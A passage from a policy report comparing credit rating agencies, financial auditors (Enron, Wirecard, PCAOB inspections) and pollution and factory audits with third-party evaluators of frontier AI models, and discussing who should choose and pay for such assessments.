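In 2010 Congress tried to end official reliance on ratings through the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform after the crisis. The Act removed references to ratings from federal statutes and gave every federal agency a year to replace those in its own rules. Earlier that year, the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules, contained about 2,000 such references. According to Kruck, regulators had effectively carried out only a minority of the Act's requirements on ratings by the end of 2016.

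Regulators struggled because every substitute had a serious flaw:

- If a bank needs the same capital for all its assets, it has a reason to buy the riskiest ones, as happened under earlier international rules.
- Market prices show how worried investors are, but relying on them would make booms and crashes more extreme.
- Banks can grade their own assets, and regulators did allow more of this. But a bank then helps to decide how strictly the rules apply to it, and small banks may lack the skill.
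- A public rating agency would be expensive, and politicians might put pressure on it. The Federal Reserve said that supervisors did not have the resources to rate individual assets across hundreds of institutions.

The Act also gave the SEC more power over the agencies, made them disclose more about their methods and increased their legal liability, but it left the issuer-pays arrangement in place. Kruck thinks closer supervision may even have added to the agencies' authority by reassuring investors that someone was now policing them. Moody's total revenue rose from $1.8 billion in 2008 to $3.5 billion by 2015.

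Kruck explains the agencies' resilience with a hypothetical example. If regulators give an agency ten units of power, and it uses them to gain a hundred more in the market over 25 years, taking back the original ten makes little difference. By then bankers use ratings because other bankers do. The 1909 evidence supports this, since ratings affected prices even though no law mentioned them.

Rules that rely on ratings may also distort them, regardless of who pays. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, studied Egan-Jones, an agency that charges investors, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Such upgrades benefit regulated investors, who can then hold higher-yielding bonds without extra capital. Evidence from one agency is limited, but it suggests that changing who pays would not be enough to prevent distortion while regulations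 rely so heavily on ratings.

### How AI evaluators compare

| Feature | Credit rating agencies before 2008 | AI evaluators in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Issuers paid, usually only if the agency issued the rating | Some charge developers, while others take no fee but accept free computing; fees don't depend on the result |
| Choice of assessor | The issuer chose, and could reject a rating before publication | The developer chooses and controls access, but vetoes over reports are going out of use |
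| Number of clients | Thousands of issuers overall, but about a dozen arrangers in mortgage products | A handful of frontier developers |
| Official reliance | Written into well over a hundred laws and regulations | Pledges and codes call for outside assessment, but few legal consequences follow from a favourable result |
| How soon errors show | Within a year or two for many mortgage securities | Quickly for some abilities, and perhaps never for rare catastrophic risks |

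AI evaluators have a far weaker financial reason to be generous than an agency that is paid only if the client likes the rating, because an evaluator's fee, if it charges one, doesn't depend on the result. But an evaluator's need for continued access encourages generosity in a similar way to an agency's need for repeat business.

Client concentration is worse for AI evaluators than it was for rating agencies. The agencies had only about a dozen mortgage arrangers as clients, but an agency that lost all of them could still have rated companies and governments. An evaluator that specialises in frontier models has no comparable alternative market.

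An AI developer could shop too, by commissioning three assessments of the same risk and featuring only the most reassuring one in its safety report. AI evaluators disagree about methods at least as much as the agencies did about CDOs, so the bias could be large. If evaluators announced every engagement at the start, readers would at least know how many results they hadn't seen.

For catastrophic risks, reputation is likely to discipline AI evaluators less than it did the rating agencies. Moody's graded thousands of securities, so investors could count the failures. But suppose an evaluator puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 0.1% when it is really 1%. There is still about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one, and the evaluator will then appear to have been right. This corresponds to a tiny *p* in Bolton and colleagues' model, where an assessor can inflate its ratings with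 almost no risk of exposure. Mistakes about what an AI model can do come to light sooner, because other people can test it once it is public.

Policymakers still have the most freedom to avoid repeating the rating agencies' history in deciding how the law relies on AI evaluators. If a law let developers release a model only with a pass from a recognised evaluator, they would have to pay for one, and the few recognised evaluators would have customers even if their work was poor. A law could instead require developers to have their models assessed and the assessments published, and leave a public authority to decide on release after reading the evidence. This would be slower, and the authority would need its own experts.

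Kruck sees a dilemma for regulators, because the most capable intermediary is the natural choice but also the hardest to control or replace later. Governments would be less likely to lose the ability to assess AI systems themselves if they kept funding bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and had them repeat some private assessments.

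## Financial auditors: legal duties, fees and missed frauds

Financial auditors, like credit rating agencies, take fees from the companies they judge, but they work under much tighter rules. US law requires companies with publicly traded shares to be audited, detailed standards govern the work, and a public body created in 2002 inspects it. Auditors therefore have most of the powers and duties that AI evaluators lack, but they have still missed some very large frauds.

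### What an audit promises

A company's managers prepare its accounts, which report what it earned, owns and owes. An auditor, usually an accounting firm, examines the accounts and the evidence behind them, then gives an opinion on whether they fairly present the company's finances under the accounting rules. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) traces the American audit requirement to the stock market crash of 1929. Congress responded to the crash by making listed companies file financial reports and have outside auditors review them.

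The company pays for the audit, and before 2002 its managers usually chose the auditor. Yet in 1984 the US Supreme Court described a "public watchdog" function and held that auditors owe their ultimate allegiance to the company's creditors and shareholders, and to the investing public. In the RIT model, the SEC is the regulator, the company is the target, and the auditor is an intermediary that the target hires.

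Managers want an unqualified or "clean" opinion, which means the auditor considers the accounts fair. In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts apart from a stated problem. In an adverse opinion, the auditor rejects them, and in a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion, for instance because it couldn't get enough evidence.

A clean audit opinion provides less assurance than many readers think. A large company makes millions of transactions, so auditors test samples and concentrate on the areas where a serious error is most likely. They aim for reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to affect an investor's decision. Forged documents or collusion can still deceive a careful auditor. A clean opinion also does not mean the company will survive, since accurate accounts can describe a business that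 is about to fail.

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public expects of an audit and what auditors promise. A clean opinion does not rule out fraud or a sudden collapse, though many people assume it does. Auditors can cite this gap as an excuse after a scandal, but the excuse is fair only if the ordinary checks would have missed the fraud.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

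Enron, a Texas energy company, kept debts and losses out of its accounts by moving them to partnerships that it treated as separate businesses. In late 2001 it admitted that some of these partnerships belonged in its accounts, cut the profits it had previously reported by about $650 million, and went bankrupt within weeks.

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting and other services. For the year 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for the other work. An Andersen partner who refused to approve the accounts would have put $52 million a year at risk. Selling both was normal at the time. By 1999, other services brought in 66% of the major accounting firms' revenue and 70% of their profits, according to figures that Moore and colleagues cite. A ban on the other work would have removed only about half of the money Andersen received from Enron, and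 the audit fee alone would still have given it a strong reason to keep Enron happy.

Andersen had a Professional Standards Group to hold its auditors to the highest standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron. Some people at Andersen knew the right answer, but nothing in the firm's structure ensured that it prevailed. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Logothetis draws on press reports to explain how this could happen. Partners had come to have stronger financial incentives of their own, and local offices had grown more independent, so enforcing standards from the centre became harder.

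Andersen had other audit failures besides Enron, at least one of them larger. Waste Management, another client, had overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and regulators found that Andersen had helped to hide the true figures. After Enron collapsed, WorldCom, also a client, cut its reported profits by $9 billion. Andersen collapsed in 2002, after a jury convicted it of obstructing the Enron investigation. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

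### Wirecard and EY

Wirecard, a German payments company, reported large revenues from partner firms that handled payments for it in countries where it had no licence. It told its auditor, EY, that a trustee held much of the resulting cash in escrow accounts at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. In June 2020, after EY had given it clean audit opinions for about a decade, Wirecard disclosed that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist and filed for insolvency.

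Auditors routinely check with banks directly, but The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years* reports that EY did not do so with OCBC between 2016 and 2018. Instead, it accepted documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. OCBC later said that neither the trustee nor Wirecard had ever had an escrow account there, according to Fortune (2020). In 2019 Wirecard told EY that the money had moved to the Philippines, and EY accepted statements that appeared to come from accounts there.

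The Wirecard fraud nearly came to light much earlier, in March 2016, when the trustee almost revealed the truth because people in Singapore, Dubai and Munich had failed to coordinate their stories (*EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016*, The Irish Times, 2023). Wirecard's managers scrambled for an explanation, and the trustee then assured EY that he did hold the cash. EY should have checked with the bank at that point, because the trustee had just changed his story and was not a reliable source.

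EY has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws. But these laws protect the account holder, who can normally waive secrecy. If the trustee had refused, EY could have withheld its clean opinion.

EY could also have checked whether the business behind the cash was real. An investigation led by the accountant Martin Wambach pointed out that the revenue Wirecard reported from its partners never produced any cash inflows. Wambach thought EY should have examined the electronic payment systems of two of those partners, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*.

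In 2023 Germany's audit regulator, APAS, found that EY had breached its professional duty in auditing Wirecard's accounts for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of companies "of public interest", though EY could renew existing contracts, according to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*. Compliance Chief 360's *EY Germany Fined Over Wirecard Audits* reports that five current and former EY auditors faced fines of €23,000 to €300,000. APAS did not formally decide whether EY had acted intentionally or negligently.

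EY's fine was less than 0.03% of the missing cash. The commercial damage was probably greater, because it lost Commerzbank, DWS and KfW as clients and had won no significant new ones by the time of the ban, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023).

### Bias without corruption

Economists have usually treated auditor independence as a choice between doing an honest job and colluding with managers. Moore and colleagues think deliberate corruption is the exception. They argue from several kinds of psychological experiment that most auditors who favour a client believe they are being objective.

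When people divide scarce resources, they sincerely think they deserve more than an independent observer would give them. People on opposite sides of a dispute each find support for their own side in the same information. Even a superficial connection to one side changes how a person interprets ambiguous facts. People are also less cautious about approving someone else's biased proposal than about making one themselves. This last result is a particular problem for auditors because their job is to approve or reject figures that the client has prepared.

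Professional training doesn't seem to remove the problem, since studies of professionals have found the same biases. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports later experiments that tested whether people merely say what suits the party they are connected with, by comparing participants' public statements with their private judgements. The connection influenced both, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective, which suggests that they believed what they said.

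Moore and colleagues (2006) also describe how a small favour could grow into a fraud. In the first year, an auditor lets through a practice at the edge of what the rules allow. The next year, the client goes slightly past that edge, and the auditor can't object without admitting that the earlier decision was doubtful. In the third year, the auditor accepts a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it. By the fourth, the auditor and client are both covering it up. This is a hypothesis about cases like Enron rather than a finding, but it explains how honest people might gradually become involved in a fraud they would have refused to join at the start.

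The experiments establish that the bias exists, but not how large it is in a real audit, where colleagues review the work and the auditor may have to defend it in court. Some studies of real audits found that high consulting fees biased auditors' judgement, but others disputed those results. The accounting scholar Mark Nelson wanted more data before any further reform. In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006), Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied that doing nothing was the greater risk.

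If Moore and colleagues are right, a search for incriminating emails will usually find nothing, because auditors who are unaware of their bias have no reason to write them. Disclosing a conflict may not help much either. According to a summary by Management And Accounting Web, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in 2002 that investors can't work out how far to discount a conflicted auditor's opinion, and that disclosure might even make the auditor more biased. That would be a problem for AI evaluators, whose AEF-1 standard relies heavily on disclosure.

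### Do lawsuits and reputation keep auditors honest?

The usual defence of auditors is that they have too much to lose from a bad audit, because investors can sue them and clients want an auditor the market trusts. Enron's fees were a tiny part of Andersen's worldwide income, so by this argument Andersen should have dropped Enron rather than risk the firm.

One weakness of the argument is that individual partners carry out a firm's audits. A large firm can survive losing a client, but the partner in charge may have built a career on that client. Timing also discourages honesty. A critical report is certain to anger the client immediately, and companies are in fact more likely to change auditors after receiving one, while a lawsuit over a lenient report is years away and may never come.

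In 1995, Congress also limited how much auditors could owe in lawsuits. Suppose investors lose $100 million in a fraud, a court holds the auditor 20% responsible, and the company is bankrupt. Under the old rule, the investors could recover the full $100 million from the auditor. The new law generally limited the auditor's liability to its own share, $20 million, unless it had knowingly taken part in the fraud. This is fairer to an auditor that was only careless, but it also weakens the incentive to audit carefully.

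Threats work best on people who know they are breaking a rule, but sometimes fail even with them. In 2000, news broke that partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) regularly held investments in companies the firm audited. *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, by Bazerman and Lowenstein, reports that few partners had complied with the ban on such investments, even though it was unambiguous and they had been warned of close scrutiny.

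Audit firms suffer severe legal and reputational damage once a scandal is public, as Andersen's collapse and EY's loss of clients in Germany suggest. The threat of that damage does much less to restrain the many small decisions that come before a scandal.

### The reforms of 2002

In June 2000, before Enron collapsed, the SEC proposed to stop auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audited. The large firms lobbied hard and increased their political donations, and members of Congress pressed the SEC to retreat. The resulting compromise only required companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for each kind of work.

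After Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which changed four things about auditors:

- Auditors can no longer sell many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. Tax services remain legal, and the new regulator can grant exemptions case by case.
- The partner leading an audit has to hand over after five years. The firm can stay indefinitely, so the new partner may still have to defend a colleague's old decisions.
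- A committee of outside directors, including a financial expert, now hires and oversees the auditor in place of the managers. The fee still comes from the company.
- The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit under the SEC's supervision, sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them.

Moore and colleagues thought that the changes to the independence rules improved the appearance of independence more than independence itself. They would have preferred companies to change audit firms on a fixed schedule, because a new firm has no past mistakes to hide.

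Limits on consulting are at least easy to enforce, because they turn a vague duty into a number. Britain caps what an auditor can earn from other services to a company it audits. EY exceeded the cap at the steelmaker Evraz, according to the Financial Reporting Council's *Sanctions against Ernst & Young LLP* (2024). The regulator took back the £121,305 profit on the excess and added a £130,000 penalty, without having to prove that the money influenced the audit.

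### What the inspectors found

The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. It chooses most audits by risk and some at random, and checks whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. If not, it records a "Part I.A deficiency". The Center for Audit Quality represents the industry, but its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* correctly points out that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong, and that the inspected audits may not represent the rest.

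The Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market. The figures below come from the PCAOB, Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) and Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026).

| Year of inspection | Deficient audits, Big Four | Deficient audits, all inspected firms |
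|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% | — |
| 2021 | 16% | — |
| 2022 | 26% | — |
| 2023 | 26% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 38% |
| 2025 | 8% | 23% |

In 2023, almost half of the audits inspectors examined lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. Few of these audits were followed by a scandal at the company, and without inspections hardly anyone would have known about the poor work.

The improvement in 2025 came during a political attack on the PCAOB. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that part. The SEC forced out the PCAOB's chair in July 2025, later replaced all but one of its members, and cut its budget and staff. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that penalties fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent 40 years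 at EY. Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that in August 2026 the PCAOB was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. The board still uses some of its powers. In November it moved to revoke the registration of 97 audit firms, the largest such group in its history, according to O'Bannon's *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (2026).

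In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, doubts that the firms' audits improved as much as their inspection results. EY's deficiency rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5% in two years. Kramer puts the odds that chance explains the latest fall at 1 in 6,000, and calculates that the earlier trend would have taken the Big Four's rate to about 17%, not 8%. The four firms' reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings, though he admits this is speculation. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026).

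The other results don't show whether audits improved or inspections became laxer. Rates also fell steeply at smaller American firms, from 52% to 18% among those the PCAOB inspects every year, so if inspectors were lenient, they weren't lenient only with the most powerful firms. At the foreign affiliates of the global networks, the rate rose slightly, from 24% to 26%, which is hard to reconcile with laxer inspections everywhere. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* says that inspectors worldwide also reported slightly more problems in 2025. Something changed in the United States in particular, but the public can't find out whether it was the audits or the inspections, because the law keeps most of the inspection process secret. The PCAOB says it is still trying to identify the causes.

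Logothetis now wants inspectors to look first at each firm's system of quality control and to use individual audits to check how the system works in practice. A small sample of audits is a weak basis for judging a whole firm. But Andersen's Professional Standards Group would have looked excellent in a review of the firm's procedures, and an inspector would have had to read the Enron file to discover that Andersen had overruled the group.

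It is hard to say how much the 2002 reforms achieved overall. Nobody inspected audits in this way before the PCAOB existed, so there is no earlier deficiency rate for comparison. Research on consulting fees is disputed, so the benefit of the consulting ban is also uncertain. Inspection is the reform most likely to have improved audits, and even Kramer, who distrusts the latest figures, credits it with substantial progress since 2002. But the Big Four's deficiency rate more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, so that progress has been uneven and could be reversed.

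### What auditors have that AI evaluators lack

| | Financial auditors | AI evaluators in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Listed companies must have an audit every year | Mostly voluntary pledges and private agreements |
| Access | Auditors can demand records and explanations, and qualify their opinion if a company refuses | The developer decides what to show |
| Standards | Detailed rules for accounts and for audits | Minimum conditions and general guidance |
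| Liability | Investors can sue, and regulators can fine or ban | No established liability to people who rely on a report |
| Inspection | A public body re-examines a selection of audits | None |

A legal mandate ensures that an assessment takes place, and it would stop companies from withdrawing silently, an option METR had to offer them. But a mandate doesn't ensure that the assessment is good. Enron and Wirecard, for example, both committed fraud despite compulsory annual audits.

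Access matters more, because no one can audit what they can't see, but neither scandal happened because a company denied its auditor access. EY didn't use an obvious check that was available to it, and Andersen ignored correct advice from its own experts. AI evaluators have spent much of their effort on getting better access, which they need, but the auditors' record suggests that evaluators should also expect someone to check how they used it.

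Accepted standards and public inspection together seem to be the most valuable protection. Because auditors routinely confirm cash with the bank, outsiders could say exactly what EY had failed to do. Nobody could judge an AI evaluation as precisely, since there is no agreed list of checks that a competent evaluator must make. Inspectors apply the standards to ordinary work, before anyone has lost money. But inspection can weaken without any change in the law, as Kramer fears has happened at the PCAOB. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI auditors, which would face the same risk.

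The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality control private for 12 months and publishes them if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then. The PCAOB (2026) used this rule in September to release further parts of two earlier inspection reports. An AI evaluator could easily agree the same terms with a developer, which would have time to fix a weakness but couldn't keep an unfixed one secret.

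### Risk has no ledger

Accounts describe past events, and other people usually have a record of them. If a company says it has €1 billion in a bank, the bank can confirm or deny it. If it reports a sale, there should be a customer, a delivery and a payment. Wirecard had to invent evidence for each of these, and an honest answer from OCBC would have exposed it.

An AI evaluator can't check the claim that a model won't sabotage its developer against an outside record, the way a financial auditor can check a cash balance with a bank. The claim is about the future and covers situations that no one has tested. An evaluator can collect evidence for and against it, but an AI audit as thorough as the best financial audit would still leave much more room for judgement.

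Psychologists' experiments suggest that people unconsciously favour their own side most easily when the facts are ambiguous, and an estimate of catastrophic risk is far more ambiguous than a bank balance. AI evaluators therefore probably need stronger protection against bias than financial auditors do, although they now have much less.

An evaluator can still check parts of an AI developer's account the way an auditor checks cash. Computing suppliers have records of what the developer used, which the evaluator could compare with the developer's own list of training runs. System logs show whether monitoring was switched on, and dated documents show whether a safety test came before or after the decision to release. An evaluator who collects these records from their source, rather than accepting the developer's screenshots, will avoid EY's mistake. Evaluators still have to use judgement to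 decide what the records imply about the danger.

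## Changing who chooses and pays the assessor

Under the usual arrangement for audits and credit ratings, known as "auditee pays", the assessed company chooses the assessor, negotiates the fee and pays it, and often nobody checks the assessor's work. A reform can change any one of these four features without changing the others. For example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took the choice of auditor away from a company's managers and created inspectors to check audits, but the company still pays. METR takes no fee from developers, but it needs their consent to study their internal systems.

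The best evidence on what happens when all four change at once comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reported to both the plant and the regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for a false report. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

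But the plants hired and paid the auditors, and many were in effect paying for a passing report. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably skipping many of the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review.

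The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of research money |
| How much | Whatever the two agreed | A flat 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
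| Who checked | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which measured 20% of the readings again without warning |

The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned the top rate and the least accurate quarter earned the bottom rate. Late that year, the colleges also checked some plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare how honest auditors were under the two systems.

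Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors seem to have invented figures low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so better auditors can't explain the improvement. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors reported 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with only 14% of the colleges' readings.

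Plants in the new system then reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants in the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. Capping the highest readings reduced the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

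Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly on plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly over it had little to fear from an honest report. Better assessments of AI developers may likewise change little if nobody acts on unfavorable findings.

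### What the experiment can't show

The researchers changed everything together, so they can't say how much each part contributed, but they have two clues. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect pay. Audit firms that had recently had a reading checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, where the plant still chose and paid them. The researchers didn't randomise either change, so the evidence is tentative, but it suggests that checking auditors' work can help even if the company being audited pays them.

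Duflo and colleagues think random assignment, higher fees and checks on auditors work best together. Without checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee without doing more work, or pass some of it back to the plant. With checks but no random assignment, an auditor known for leniency would still attract clients. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

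Pollution is also unusually easy to measure again. A college can put the same instrument in the same chimney ten days later, but forecasts of how a model will behave can't be checked this way. A second evaluator could repeat the first one's tests and catch fabrication or carelessness. But if both used the same faulty method, they would agree on a wrong result, and a bonus for agreement would encourage evaluators to think alike. A safer scheme would pay for accuracy only on questions with a checkable answer, such as whether the evaluator noticed a flaw that someone had planted in the developer's monitoring.

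Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 firms audited the plants in the study, and more volunteered for the new system than it could use. AI has only a handful of experienced evaluators, most of them specialists. Random assignment could send an expert on deception to judge a biology test. Whoever assigned evaluators would therefore have to match them to the risk, and sometimes only one would be suitable.

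### Factory audits for global brands

Many large companies require their suppliers to follow codes of conduct on child labour, wages and safety, and use private auditors to check compliance. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied 16,795 such audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company. The companies buying from these factories nearly always decided which ones to audit and whether the buyer or the supplier would pay.

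Across audits of the same factory, auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid, about 5.9 instead of 6.5. They also reported 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before, even after accounting for how factories tend to improve between audits. Better-trained teams reported more violations, and all-male teams reported fewer than mixed or all-female ones.

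Nobody inspected these factories a second time to establish the true number of violations, so a lower count could mean fewer violations or a more lenient auditor. Leniency is the likelier explanation, because the auditing company's staff said that a factory's record didn't determine who paid. The 8% effect is much smaller than the 80% fall in Gujarat, although the two figures measure different things. It may be smaller because suppliers who paid for an audit still couldn't easily shop for an auditor, since the brand had ordered the audit. If so, who chooses the assessor matters more than who pays.

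The finding on returning auditors poses a problem for embedded AI evaluators, who need weeks to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year if they must first learn a client's books. Short and colleagues recommend regularly rotating the individual auditors. An evaluation organisation with enough people could do both by staying with a developer for several years and replacing some of its team each year.

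Giving developers more evaluators to choose from won't necessarily make assessments stricter. Short and Toffel report in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* that monitors tend to be more lenient when they face more competition.

### When investors pay for ratings

Investors could pay for credit ratings, as they did before the 1970s, but they have interests of their own. Those who own a company's bonds gain from a high rating, while those who have bet against the bonds gain from a low one.

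CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which graduate business students acted as rating analysts. They gave a company a higher rating when an important client of their agency owned its securities and a lower one when the client had bet against it. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated enough to scrutinise the rating.

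Students aren't professional analysts, but at least one real agency has faced the same temptation. In 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones, a rating agency that charges investors, for falsely saying that it didn't know what positions its clients held. Its founder, who was also its main analyst, had received information about a client's position at least three times. The case doesn't show that the agency's ratings were biased.

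Comparisons of accuracy also don't clearly favor issuer-paid or investor-paid agencies. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), in *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, found that the issuer-paid Moody's was slower to identify default risk than Rapid Ratings, which charges subscribers. But Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P, which charges issuers, was stricter and more accurate than the investor-paid Egan-Jones, while Fitch, which also charges issuers, was more lenient and no more accurate. Differences between agencies seem to matter at least as much as who pays them.

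An agency with a different source of income can still be useful as a competitor. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality* (Xia, 2014) found that S&P's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, which investors pay, began to rate the same company. This was probably because S&P had to worry more about its reputation once investors could compare the two. A second AI evaluator that the developer didn't pay could have a similar effect on the first, even if the second was no more skilled.

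Payment by issuers may also have had a benefit. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that a contract with the issuer gives the agency more private information. It finds that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they started to charge issuers, and it attributes the higher ratings that Jiang and colleagues observed to better information. That alone doesn't easily explain why S&P raised its ratings only where it had more reason to please the issuer. Both effects could be real, and reformers who cut the tie between an assessor and a company to reduce bias risk losing information too.

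### The American plan to assign raters

After the financial crisis, Senator Al Franken proposed that a public utility or self-regulatory body, rather than the issuer, assign a rating agency to each complex securities deal. The Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study the idea and then adopt it unless another system would serve investors better, according to Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*.

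Congress had made assignment the default, but in December 2012 SEC staff recommended more research before any decision, as Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reports. That recommendation was enough to hold up assignment. The provision remains in the U.S. Code as *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings*, but S&P and Fitch were still charging issuers when Qin and Zhou published their comparison in 2025.

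A smaller reform was easier to achieve. Duflo and colleagues note that in 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to require payment upfront. This made the fee less dependent on a favourable rating, though the issuer still chose the agency.

### Who could pay for AI assessments

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the developer but recommend none because there is so little evidence on how well each works. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention.

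*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, decide who qualifies as an assessor, and rotate assessors between companies. An assessor could then criticise one developer without losing a fee. But it might still hesitate to offend the industry as a whole, since developers that disliked the fund's assessors could stop contributing. The paper suggests that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money. The Forum represents the developers and thinks they should decide how deep an assessment goes, so the fund would need firm protection from the influence of the Forum and its members.

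Brundage and colleagues also mention compulsory levies and funding pools that a regulator would administer. Every developer above a certain size would pay, and the regulator would select the assessor. This is the closest equivalent to the Gujarat system. Developers couldn't punish an assessor by withholding money, but politicians could cut the regulator's budget or replace its leaders, as happened at the PCAOB in 2025. An assessor who wanted more work would also have reason to please whoever was in charge.

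**Insurers.** An insurer that covers a developer against claims could choose and pay an assessor before setting the premium. Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they want accurate assessments more than a developer does. But they care only about losses they would have to pay for. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident does $1 billion of damage or $1 trillion, so it has little reason to pay for research into the larger disaster. Koivula and Tlaie favour lower premiums for developers that undergo credible assessments. They acknowledge that AI's risks are harder to insure than those of cars, because one failure could affect the whole world. They therefore also want laws that clarify who is liable for harm, to give developers a reason to invest in rigorous independent evaluations.

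Governments can fund assessors directly, as Britain does with its AI Security Institute and the United States does with its counterpart. Both institutes use their own staff as assessors. Public funding removes commercial ties to the developer and can pay for work no customer would buy. But governments also buy AI systems and want their own countries' companies to succeed, so a public assessor may come under pressure not to embarrass an important supplier. Its budget also has to compete with other public spending.

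**Philanthropy.** Donors already support METR and other nonprofits. Koivula and Tlaie call this money unpredictable and too little to support a large industry, though they would welcome donations to their fund. Brundage and colleagues suggest that donors, among others, pay for independent checks on the quality of audits. This is a good use of donations, because developers have little reason to fund a study that might show that their favourable audits were poorly done. An evaluator funded by donors depends on their priorities instead of on fees.

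Large business customers could also pay for assessments, which would resemble investor-paid ratings. A bank that wants to use a model needs to know whether it is reliable, but once the bank has built products around the model, it may not welcome a negative assessment.

### How large a levy would be

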